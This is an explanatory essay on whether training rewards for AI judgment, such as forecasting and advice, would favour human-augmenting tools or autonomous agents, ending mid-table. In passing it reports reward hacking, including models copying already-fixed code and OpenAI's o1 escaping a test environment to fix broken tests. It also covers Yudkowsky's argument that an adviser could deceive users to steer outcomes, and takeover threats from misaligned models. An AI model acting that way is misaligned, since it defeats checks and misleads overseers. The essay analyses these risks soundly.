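# Would Better Training Signals for AI Judgment Favor Human Augmentation or Autonomous Agents?

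## What is rewarded in training, and what it would mean to favor people or agents

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. They first learn to predict text. Developers then have them attempt tasks and reinforce whatever worked. This second stage depends on a training signal, which is anything used in training to show how good an output was, such as a test result, a person's rating, another model's grade, or how a predicted event turned out.

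Good training signals are easier to get in some fields than in others. A computer can check code in seconds, but it has no comparable way to check advice about whether to sell a house. Models have improved fastest at work that a machine can check, and so far this has helped AI systems that act alone more than systems that help people decide. Some researchers propose to correct the imbalance by building rewards for forecasting, advice and deliberation. Others answer that a model with better judgment is also a better agent. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the word "favor" in at least three ways.

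### How a score changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes reinforcement learning for language models as sampling multiple answers to multiple questions, adjusting the model toward the correct answers, and then repeating the process with the same questions.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program scored every answer, and the training algorithm then compared each score *r* with the scores of the whole group:

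advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct answers and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. Although nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, DeepSeek's experimental model went from solving 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition on the first attempt to 77.9%.

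If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry that builds training tasks, and several said they want a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time.

### Why code got automatic checks and advice did not

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes by comparing a model's output with a known answer or by testing it. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short script extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the script runs the function on a few inputs and checks the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, which software such as Lean or Isabelle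 can check line by line, as well as database lookups and games that end in a win or a loss.

Another of Lambert's examples is a request to explain opportunity cost. A good response is clear, accurate, complete and helpful, but there is no answer key to check it against. For requests like this, developers have mostly relied on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores every answer during training in place of the raters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where and What to Reward?* that developers use a reward model because human preferences are costly to collect at scale. Developers therefore collect one large set of preferences and train on it once.

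A model under training tends to drift toward answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its mathematics and coding tasks. It used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage of training, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. DeepSeek's reward for helpfulness was based on 66,000 comparisons in which an earlier DeepSeek model judged pairs of answers, so it reflected human opinion only indirectly.

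Automatic checks are harder to fool, but a program can still pass its tests and be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training with program-checked rewards, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to this kind of failure above every other quality in a training task. One of them described models that "solved" a bug by looking up later versions of the code, where somebody had already fixed it.

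What makes a task easy to check in the first place? Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) names five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the check tracks real quality closely
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are

A competition problem with an answer key has the first four, and averaging over many problems supplies something like the fifth. Advice about leaving a secure job for a start-up has perhaps none of them. Reasonable people disagree about what a good outcome would be, the outcome takes years to arrive, and nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. Luck also adds a lot of noise, since a sound decision can end badly. Wei's own example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

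Developers can partly get around this by writing a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and having a language model grade each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes such rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but one that depends strongly on the grader. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an open-ended answer may satisfy some parts of a request and miss others. Two quite different answers may also both be good. Training signals for advice therefore exist, but they depend on a person's or a model's opinion of the answer, and they seldom measure what happened to the person who followed it.

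The difference shows in what laboratories train on, which is mostly tasks that teach a model to carry something out. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and code came first. Growth has since moved to office workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record, and interest is rising in long tasks that run across several applications. One founder explained the move to office work by saying that laboratories care about what is valuable and quantifiable, and office work is both. A single task, with its grader, usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes a related distinction, with some exceptions, between AI that builds new technology and AI that helps people understand and predict the world. It lists better feedback loops among the advantages of building.

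### Scoring a probability

Judgment means estimating what is true or likely and weighing what to do, when no immediate check exists. One part of judgment does get checked eventually. For example, anyone can score a March forecast that a bill will pass by June once July arrives.

The usual score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

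Could the forecaster do better by exaggerating? Say that 70% is what she really believes. Stating 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she states 90% instead, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. This holds for any belief *p* and any stated probability *q*, because the expected score works out as

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

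The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Squaring is essential because, with the plain gap, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would score better by overstating her confidence.

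A simple right-or-wrong reward has a similar flaw, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models on factual questions. As expected, DeepSeek's R1 left 81 questions unattempted, against 480 for the company's earlier V3. The results for calibration were mixed. On questions both models attempted, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.50 in V3 to 0.32 in R1. In a family of smaller models, it rose from 0.60 in the ordinary version to 0.68 in the reasoning version, though most of that change came from imitating a reasoning model's answers and not from reinforcement learning. Right-or-wrong rewards leave calibration more or less to chance, whereas the Brier score rewards it directly. But the Brier score can be calculated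 only once the outcome is known, and it does not measure which goals a person should pursue.

### Tools, agents and the order of development

A judgment-support tool is an AI system whose output informs a person's decision. Examples in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) include forecasting systems, high-quality fact-checkers, and assistants that help people avoid big mistakes. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person deciding each one. Augmentation means using AI to help people decide or work better, rather than to replace them.

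These terms describe ways of using a model, and the same model can be used in both ways. A model that compares three suppliers and reports to the purchasing manager is a tool. The same model becomes an agent when it is connected to the ordering system and instructed to keep the warehouse stocked. Training tasks can also apply to both uses. Barber and Denain describe an exercise in which a model operates a copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. That skill could be used by an analyst or by a program that trades by itself.

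The hope of helping one use more than the other is an instance of an older idea, differential development, which means deliberately advancing some technologies sooner or further than riskier ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes and critiques in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom wanted to hold back dangerous technologies as well as speed up beneficial ones. The working paper *Differential technology development* emphasizes relative timing, so that risk-reducing technologies can make the others safer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply the idea to AI but focus only on speeding up good applications, which they argue is easier and provokes less opposition than slowing down risky ones. They consider it a drawback if an application also speeds up AI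 in general.

Nielsen objects that people disagree, often with great confidence, about which technologies belong on which side. His most striking example is Bostrom's own paper, which listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could advise on policy. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it there.

### Three meanings of "favor"

The claim that judgment rewards would favor people over agents may mean that **tools gain more than agents** from the same training. This standard is demanding because equal gains for tools and agents would not meet it. It fits Bostrom's remark that developments which advance offense and defense equally are neutral for security.

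A weaker claim is that **the balance shifts** toward tools, giving them a larger share of the total gains than they get from today's training mix, even if agents still gain more. Forethought's 2024 essay advocates something similar when it calls for high "epistemic capabilities", roughly the ability to find out and convey what is true, at a given level of general capability.

Or the claim may be that **agents end up less capable** than they would otherwise have been. This version matters most to people who mainly fear what powerful agents might do, and no improvement in tools can make it true.

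A hypothetical example shows how the three can differ. Suppose one unit of today's training adds 3 points to what agents can do and 1 point to what tools can do, while one unit of judgment training adds 2 points to each. A laboratory now runs ten units of today's training and is considering one unit of judgment training.

| Invented case | Agents gain | Tools gain | Tools' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
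| Ten units of today's training | 30 | 10 | 25.0% |
| The same ten, plus one judgment unit | 32 | 12 | 27.3% |
| Nine of today's units and one judgment unit | 29 | 11 | 27.5% |

The judgment unit adds 2 points each to tools and agents, so it never helps tools more than agents. If the unit is added to today's training, agents gain 2 points. If it replaces a unit of that training, they lose 1 point overall. The tools' share rises in both cases, but the gap between agents and tools narrows from 20 points to 18 only when the unit is a replacement. The points measure what the systems can do, not how much better people decide with a tool's help.

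Nobody has measured how much a given amount of judgment training improves a model's help to people and its work as an agent, but Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got mathematics problems with an automatic check, and another got open-ended chat requests scored by a reward model. The two finished almost level on a standard mathematics test (79.8% against 79.2%) and on a coding test (82.9% against 82.3%). In open-ended conversation, the chat-trained copy won 61.2% of its comparisons with a reference model, and the mathematics-trained copy won 29.9%. Gains spread well beyond the kind of task that was rewarded, so any estimate for judgment training should count both effects. The experiment included no tasks in which a model acts over many steps, so it did not measure the effect on agents.

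The answer therefore depends on how much a unit of judgment training improves tools and how much it improves agents, and on how that split compares with the one from today's training. It also depends on whether the new unit is added to today's training or replaces a unit of it.

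## The case that rewarding judgment helps people most

Why might judgment training tilt the balance toward people? Lukas Finnveden gave the fullest answer in the 2024 Forethought essay on "AI for epistemics", or AI that helps people find out what is true. Other writers have since added arguments about timing and about what a good AI adviser would recommend. Most of them have a broader program in mind than training rewards, but a reward is a kind of feedback, and feedback is central to the argument. Put together, their claims run as follows:

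1. AI can get better at understanding the world ahead of getting better at building things. (Empirical)
2. People are safer if it does. (Partly empirical, but it also depends on which dangers one worries about most)
3. Poor feedback holds understanding back, so methods that make up for poor feedback help understanding more than building. (Empirical)
4. Deliberate effort can bring useful tools forward by enough to matter. (Empirical)
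5. Having the tools early is worth any general speed-up in AI that the effort causes. (A weighing of costs, based on empirical estimates)
6. AI advisers with sound reasoning would warn of serious dangers, and people would act on the warnings. (Empirical)

Experiments so far bear mainly on the claim about feedback. The rest depends on argument and on individual estimates.

### Understanding and building

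Finnveden's main examples of understanding the world are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. His examples of building technology are coding, robotics, and research and development in AI and biology. He sees four differences between the two:

- Building usually gets better feedback from experience.
- Precise mathematical models are usually easier to make for building, and more helpful.
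- Building splits more easily into specialized parts, while understanding requires people to combine messy information from many fields.
- Building is usually less political, so people who want to understand something more often have to correct for political bias.

An engineer designing a battery can charge and drain a prototype hundreds of times, describe it with equations, and leave the casing to a colleague. The engineer can also try many designs and keep whichever works. An analyst who wants to know whether economic sanctions will change a government's behavior has only a handful of past cases, all different. She needs economics, history and some knowledge of the leaders involved, and she may already have an opinion about sanctions. She must also decide which theory to trust before events confirm it.

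Finnveden infers that different methods suit the two kinds of work, which may create "some opportunities" to advance one ahead of the other, though he accepts that all four differences have exceptions. The cryptographer Wei Dai has raised the concern that models might learn to reason well from scarce data only by becoming more capable at everything. Finnveden doesn't claim a clean separation, and a partial one would be enough to shift the balance. Yin and colleagues' small experiment fits a partial separation, since the choice of reward mattered much more for conversation than for mathematics. However, the conversation results came from chat comparisons, which a model can win without judging well.

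Even a complete separation would not automatically favor people over agents, because agents also need to understand the world. Progress in understanding favors people only if people use it to make the decisions.

Finnveden suspects the world would be safer with more understanding relative to building, but he is not confident. He fears that new technologies will cause accidents, mainly an AI takeover, or that people will misuse them, mainly to make biological weapons. He thinks most of this danger comes from "unforced errors". Nearly all powerful people want to avoid an AI takeover, but many underestimate the risk. If people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, Finnveden's probability of a takeover would more than halve. That is one person's estimate, but it explains why he values good advice so highly.

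Good forecasts and strategy can also help people who want more power for themselves. One concern in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) is that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political influence and then stay ahead. Finnveden proposes giving AI companies, governments and opposition parties access at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

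### Feedback for questions that nobody can check quickly

Finnveden's second argument starts from the possibility that a model learns more than its outputs show. He imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only the projected prices.

Researchers try to uncover such hidden knowledge in three ways. Scalable oversight helps people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually by giving them AI assistance. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows when no feedback directly rewards honesty.

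Finnveden expects these methods to help most where feedback is poor. Suppose, for example, that a model could answer 80 out of 100 coding questions and 80 out of 100 policy questions if it used everything it knew. Automatic tests have taught it to answer 76 of the coding questions, but human ratings have taught it to answer only 50 of the policy questions. A method that closes half of each gap adds 2 correct answers in coding and 15 in policy. The larger gain in policy depends on the model knowing more about policy than it shows. If it knows only enough to answer 52 policy questions, the same method adds one correct answer.

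Finnveden does think that models pick up some understanding of such fields while learning to predict text. He expects, again without full confidence, that work on forecasting and strategic analysis would partly add new abilities and partly draw out existing ones, somewhat reducing the amount of ability people can't reach. In an earlier essay, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he preferred methods that draw out existing abilities to methods that add new ones. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could probably use its hidden abilities to seize power even if people never drew them out. If people can draw them out, they learn what the model can do and can use the same abilities to supervise it. This part of the case favors people most directly, because it adds to what they can do with a model without adding to what the model could do by itself.

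Ought, a research organization, made an earlier version of the argument in *The spectrum* (2022). It contrasted rewarding outcomes with rewarding process, which means judging whether each step of the work makes sense. Developers can easily collect outcomes for tasks such as keeping people watching videos, designing toxic molecules, or predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes. For multi-decade forecasts or government policy, Ought called collecting them "somewhere between expensive and impossible". A business adviser trained on outcomes would learn from the returns on past product launches and hires. If it were trained on process instead, it would imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools.

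Ought also named the main weakness of its approach. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned directly from results had overtaken systems built from carefully designed steps. Ought answered that process-based systems don't have to perform better in every area. It argued that if early advanced AI causes trouble, people will probably switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, as long as someone has already worked out how to build them.

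Several experiments have tested debate, a method of scalable oversight, on people. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge picks the winner. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single AI consultant. People who held mainstream beliefs gained the most, at 15.2%.

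*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger effect. Human judges reached 57.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 41.3% based on their prior beliefs. On related subtopics the figures were 58.4% and 50.6%, but chance could easily explain that difference. AI judges had mixed results. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

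These results suggest that AI can improve people's judgment even where they have strong opinions and can't quickly check the answer. But a good model may be enough to do this without a special method. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted a strong model. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a structured method than with free use of a modern frontier model. They also noted that, in earlier comparisons, debate had beaten consultants who argued for the correct answer only half the time. An ordinary assistant that tries to be right is harder to beat. The 2026 figures compare debate with people's prior beliefs, so they don't show whether debate helps more than a good model alone. If a better general model helps people as much as a special method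 does, work on feedback has less to offer than Finnveden hopes.

Developers can also use these methods to improve models for any purpose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate mainly as a source of rewards for training a stronger model, and less as a way to assist people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that draws out what models have already learned, without using human labels. The method matched or beat human supervision on tasks with clear answers and on fuzzier ones. The researchers also used it to train a general-purpose assistant, which a developer could use as the basis for an agent. Neither paper shows how the gains divide between human augmentation and autonomous agents. Finnveden claims only that such methods help understanding disproportionately, so agents could gain too.

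The shortage of feedback is also a danger in itself. Coding and forecasting have right answers to learn from, as Forethought points out, but it is harder to tell whether a philosophical clarification actually clarifies or is just satisfying. If people reward whatever they find helpful, training could favor persuasion over truth, and the resulting tools could mislead people without anyone noticing. Using another AI as the judge doesn't solve this, because someone then has to check the judge.

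Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful by relying on current models' ordinary good sense, but it expects difficulty when developers try to make the tools excellent. The argument from feedback is therefore stronger for forecasting than for philosophy, although Finnveden counts both as understanding.

### Bringing the tools forward

Good tools help little if they arrive after the decisions they could have improved. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden says it is unclear whether AI will, by default, learn to analyze the problems it creates before or after it creates them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's main Forethought paper of 2025 treats this order as something people can change. If a system that could foresee a new kind of cyberattack were due two months after the attack became possible, developing it three months sooner would make it available a month before.

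The paper's first suggestion is better data, including better training signals. For example, developers who want an assistant that helps people avoid big mistakes could collect records of people's past mistakes. A good way of grading a task also speeds progress, because a model can then practice automatically, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself, and because developers compete to score well. Software built around a model can also help, and may be worth building for use at a critical time even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete.

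Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want AI companies and governments to set aside some computing power for beneficial tools. As AI takes over more research and development, whoever allocates computing power will increasingly decide which applications improve fastest. People also have to adopt the tools, and they can do so sooner if the interface is easier, the brand is trusted, or an institution has prepared in advance.

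Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect this to save perhaps only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable applications, but they think many months or even years may be possible for neglected ones. Market forces could still outweigh the effort, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that even a brief lead can be vital at a crucial moment.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes how success might look on an "epistemics first" path, where AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before powerful agents arrive. People who use the right systems would then understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, which grew out of an October 2025 talk, gives an example of a question for such a system, which is what would happen if California tried to secede from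 the United States.

Forethought contrasts this with a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced agents. It considers that path unusually dangerous and thinks investing in other uses of AI might help the world avoid it. It also warns that AI built into everyday information systems could manipulate people instead of helping them think.

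All of this work might speed up AI in general and leave people less time to prepare. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the effect depends on the application. An automated negotiation tool, for example, is peripheral to core AI progress. It could speed up AI by attracting more investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small.

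Other applications could matter more, since automating research in one field may help to automate it in another. For these, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would count any acceleration as a cost and compare it with the benefit of having the application sooner. Their test amounts to asking whether

*B* > *c* × *t*

where *B* is the benefit of having the application early, *t* is the number of months by which advanced AI arrives sooner, and *c* is the cost of each month of lost preparation. With a benefit of 10 and a speed-up of two months, the project is worthwhile if a lost month costs 3 but not if it costs 6. People disagree widely about that cost. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that, whatever value someone chooses, the benefits will probably be larger in at least some circumstances.

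Rewarding judgment is hard to treat as peripheral, because it changes the model itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lags well behind in choosing goals. Anthropic describes this shortfall as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor.

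The gap may be closing. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If rewards for forecasting and advice also improved this kind of research judgment, they would speed up AI development in the part of the work where people still contribute most, and the downside in Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's comparison could be large.

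### Advisers that recommend restraint

Some supporters hope that better AI advisers would help slow AI down. Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that good advisers could help the world avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capabilities that might begin once AI systems can design and build better ones.

Suppose people turn to AI advisers and trust them, and the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods and avoid self-deception. Suppose also that the advisers and their users have enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber concludes that the advisers would then recommend avoiding an intelligence explosion if, and only if, it was dangerous, and that people everywhere could use the advice to coordinate. Goldhaber is not asking developers to train in a particular recommendation, since an adviser with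 a fixed answer would lose the trust the argument depends on.

Goldhaber imagines two ways that advice could lead to action. In the first, members of the public discuss AI with their advisers and learn that they could lose out from an uncontrolled explosion. They also realize that everyone else has access to similar advice and will probably reach a similar conclusion, so people who would have kept quiet because they believed few others agreed now have a reason to speak up. In the second, governments use advisers to understand their rivals' incentives, including the incentive to sabotage one another's AI systems, and to find agreements that benefit everyone.

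Wei Dai reaches a similar conclusion in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). AI systems that are good enough at strategy might realize they are not good enough at alignment or philosophy to build their successors safely, and might then help people arrange a pause. Dai thinks strategy may be much easier to teach than philosophy. Both offer little feedback, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and models can build on simpler strategic tasks. The plan requires systems that already share people's goals, and Dai warns that misaligned ones could use better strategy to take over more easily. Anthropic also mentions that models building their own successors could be "sufficiently wise to halt development", but it is least certain about how alignment would turn out in that future.

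One commenter on Dai's essay objected that plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. Anthropic's account of a pause supports this objection, since several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Goldhaber expects advisers to help with verification too, by recommending hardware and institutions that make it possible, but governments would still have to build those institutions and submit to them.

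Goldhaber gives several other reasons for doubt: advisers might reinforce what each person already believes, people might have no good way to check whether the advice is wise, and AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. In a comment on Dai's essay, Goldhaber added that strategic competence will probably improve largely in step with general capabilities, while shared and trusted reasoning needs deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. If so, rewarding judgment would supply only part of what the hopeful case requires, and perhaps not the scarcest part. Developers could also use rewards to make models' judgment worse. Another commenter feared that they would succeed in training models to be biased against accurate assessments of the risks of scaling up AI.

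## The case that better judgment flows equally into agents

A model that gives a person good advice can give the same advice to a program, and the program can act on it immediately. People who worry about judgment rewards doubt that anyone can improve a model's judgment without agents benefiting too, though they may agree that today's training neglects forecasting and advice. Their argument goes back to a dispute in 2012, when nobody could yet test it.

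### One calculation with two endings

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the dispute in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He criticized the institute, a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

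Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as nearly the same program. Both use the available data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool explains the result to its user, including the likely consequences and the main alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so Karnofsky expected that even a generally intelligent AI could run as a tool. He thought this would be much safer and still extremely useful.

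Judgment is part of the calculation that tools and agents share, so a reward that improves it improves both, and a programmer can swap the final instruction. Readers noticed this in an online forum discussion of the passage, titled *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One commented that developers could turn a tool into an agent fairly easily, and another that people can use tools to build agents.

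Karnofsky anticipated the objection that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such teams would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but this remedy relies on controlling how people use AI, not on what developers reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a system that only suggests plans still has to understand what its user wants, predict the consequences of different actions, and find a good plan without checking every possibility. An agent needs the same abilities, and Yudkowsky wrote that "the insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides."

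Yudkowsky also thought that giving advice was not as harmless as it sounded. If developers score an adviser on how things turn out, it may do best by telling the user something false that leads to the desired result. If they score it on how accurate its predictions are, it may do best by making a prediction that comes true because the user heard it. In both cases the system chooses its words for their effect on a person, so it is already acting on the world.

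Karnofsky had treated software that advises people as the norm, and Yudkowsky disagreed with that too. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. Yudkowsky argued that programmers leave people out of most decisions because getting their input takes too much effort or adds too little.

A later post, *Tools want to become agents*, considers someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be unusually good at getting things done. The best plan could therefore be to use the AI as an agent, and a tool with better judgment would be more likely to find that plan.

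### Gwern Branwen's two claims

The writer Gwern Branwen took the argument further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later additions. Branwen makes two claims that need separate evidence. The economic claim is that people will prefer agents because agents get more done. The intelligence claim is that the ability to act also makes a system better at learning and thinking, so a tool will give worse answers than an agent could.

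Branwen supports the economic claim with Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed.

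The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. If a report needs nine hours of an AI's work and one hour of a person's checking, the checking takes a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes nine times faster, the report takes two hours and checking is half of that, so the easiest way to save more time is to stop checking.

In addition to speed, Branwen's economic argument relies on the claim that most people want a result more than advice about it. For example, a driver wants to arrive, preferably without driving. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team had made a mistake, and people's contribution then shrank mostly to preparing openings.

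Branwen begins the case for the intelligence claim with a short proof. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it has every option a tool has, and its best option must be at least as good as the tool's. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and it shows only that agents can match tools, not that they do better.

Branwen therefore adds examples of systems that improved by making choices while they learned or computed. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, or which example to study next. AlphaGo first learned to predict people's Go moves from a fixed set of games. It reached professional strength that way but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games. Branwen acknowledges that such methods are harder to build and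 can need far more computing power.

### What later events bear out

The economic claim has held up well. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before early 2025. The bottleneck has also moved toward human review, as Amdahl's law predicts. Anthropic expects review to hold back AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes. In a test on past code, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

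People still make more of the decisions than Branwen's chess example might suggest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

The evidence for the intelligence claim is mixed. Trial and error taught models things that imitation had not, as DeepSeek's jump in competition mathematics showed. But DeepSeek's model learned by attempting to answer questions during training, and afterward anyone could use it purely as a tool. A tool may therefore need training by trial and error but not permission to act in the world.

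Language models also gained much of their general ability by predicting fixed collections of text, the kind of learning that Branwen associated with tools. Branwen had considered the danger of such models behaving as agents mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, imitated agents well after training only on text prediction. This weakens the claim that intelligence requires acting, but it makes the line between tools and agents even harder to defend, since the models could act as agents without being trained to.

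*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, makes the stronger claim that models become more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped a test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was trying to complete a task, so we can't infer from this example whether training a model to give sound advice would make it take initiative.

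### Advisers built for agents

The worried view depends on judgment getting from a good adviser into an agent, and the simplest way is to connect the adviser to a model that acts. The adviser decides what to do next and the other model does it. Together they fit the definition of an autonomous agent, even though the adviser never acts. Developers can connect a forecaster to a trading program in the same way.

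Anthropic began selling this arrangement in April 2026 and describes it in *The advisor strategy* (2026). A cheaper model such as Haiku or Sonnet carries out a task and consults the more capable Opus when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make. Opus receives the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or an instruction to stop, usually in a few hundred words. Developers can add the adviser with a small change to their code.

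With Opus advising, Haiku's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet gained only 2.7 percentage points on a coding test, but the cost per task fell by 11.9%. Opus is a general-purpose model that people can also consult directly, so agents can use whatever makes it a better adviser as soon as developers connect it.

Researchers have also trained models to advise other models. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to help a stronger one whose weights they could not change. The small model writes advice for a particular task, the strong model attempts the task with that advice, and a program scores the attempt. Training then reinforces the advice that led to good scores, so the adviser learns entirely from the other model's results.

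Training the adviser mattered, because poor advice did harm. GPT-4.1 mini solved 64.8% of a set of tax problems alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained adviser also raised the newer GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The test had only 25 problems from the easiest level, so the exact figures are uncertain. On software tasks, another adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 without reducing its success rate.

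In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) look more closely at what makes advice useful to an agent. They imagine an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. Advice to look up the identifier would fix the error. More detailed advice about the flight search might be sensible, but it would change nothing, and training on it could make the adviser worse elsewhere.

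Their method starts with a separate model, which reviews imperfect attempts and proposes better advice for particular moments. The adviser then estimates how likely the agent's recorded response was with the original advice and without it:

difference = average of [log P(token, with advice) − log P(token, without advice)]

A token is a word or part of a word, and the average covers the whole response. If the difference is large in either direction, the advice probably mattered, and the adviser trains on the correction for that moment. It also trains on moments when it gave no advice but should have. When Agrawal and colleagues chose the same number of moments at random, the agents scored 2.5 to 4.9 points lower.

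| Source | Model receiving advice | Test | Alone | With adviser |
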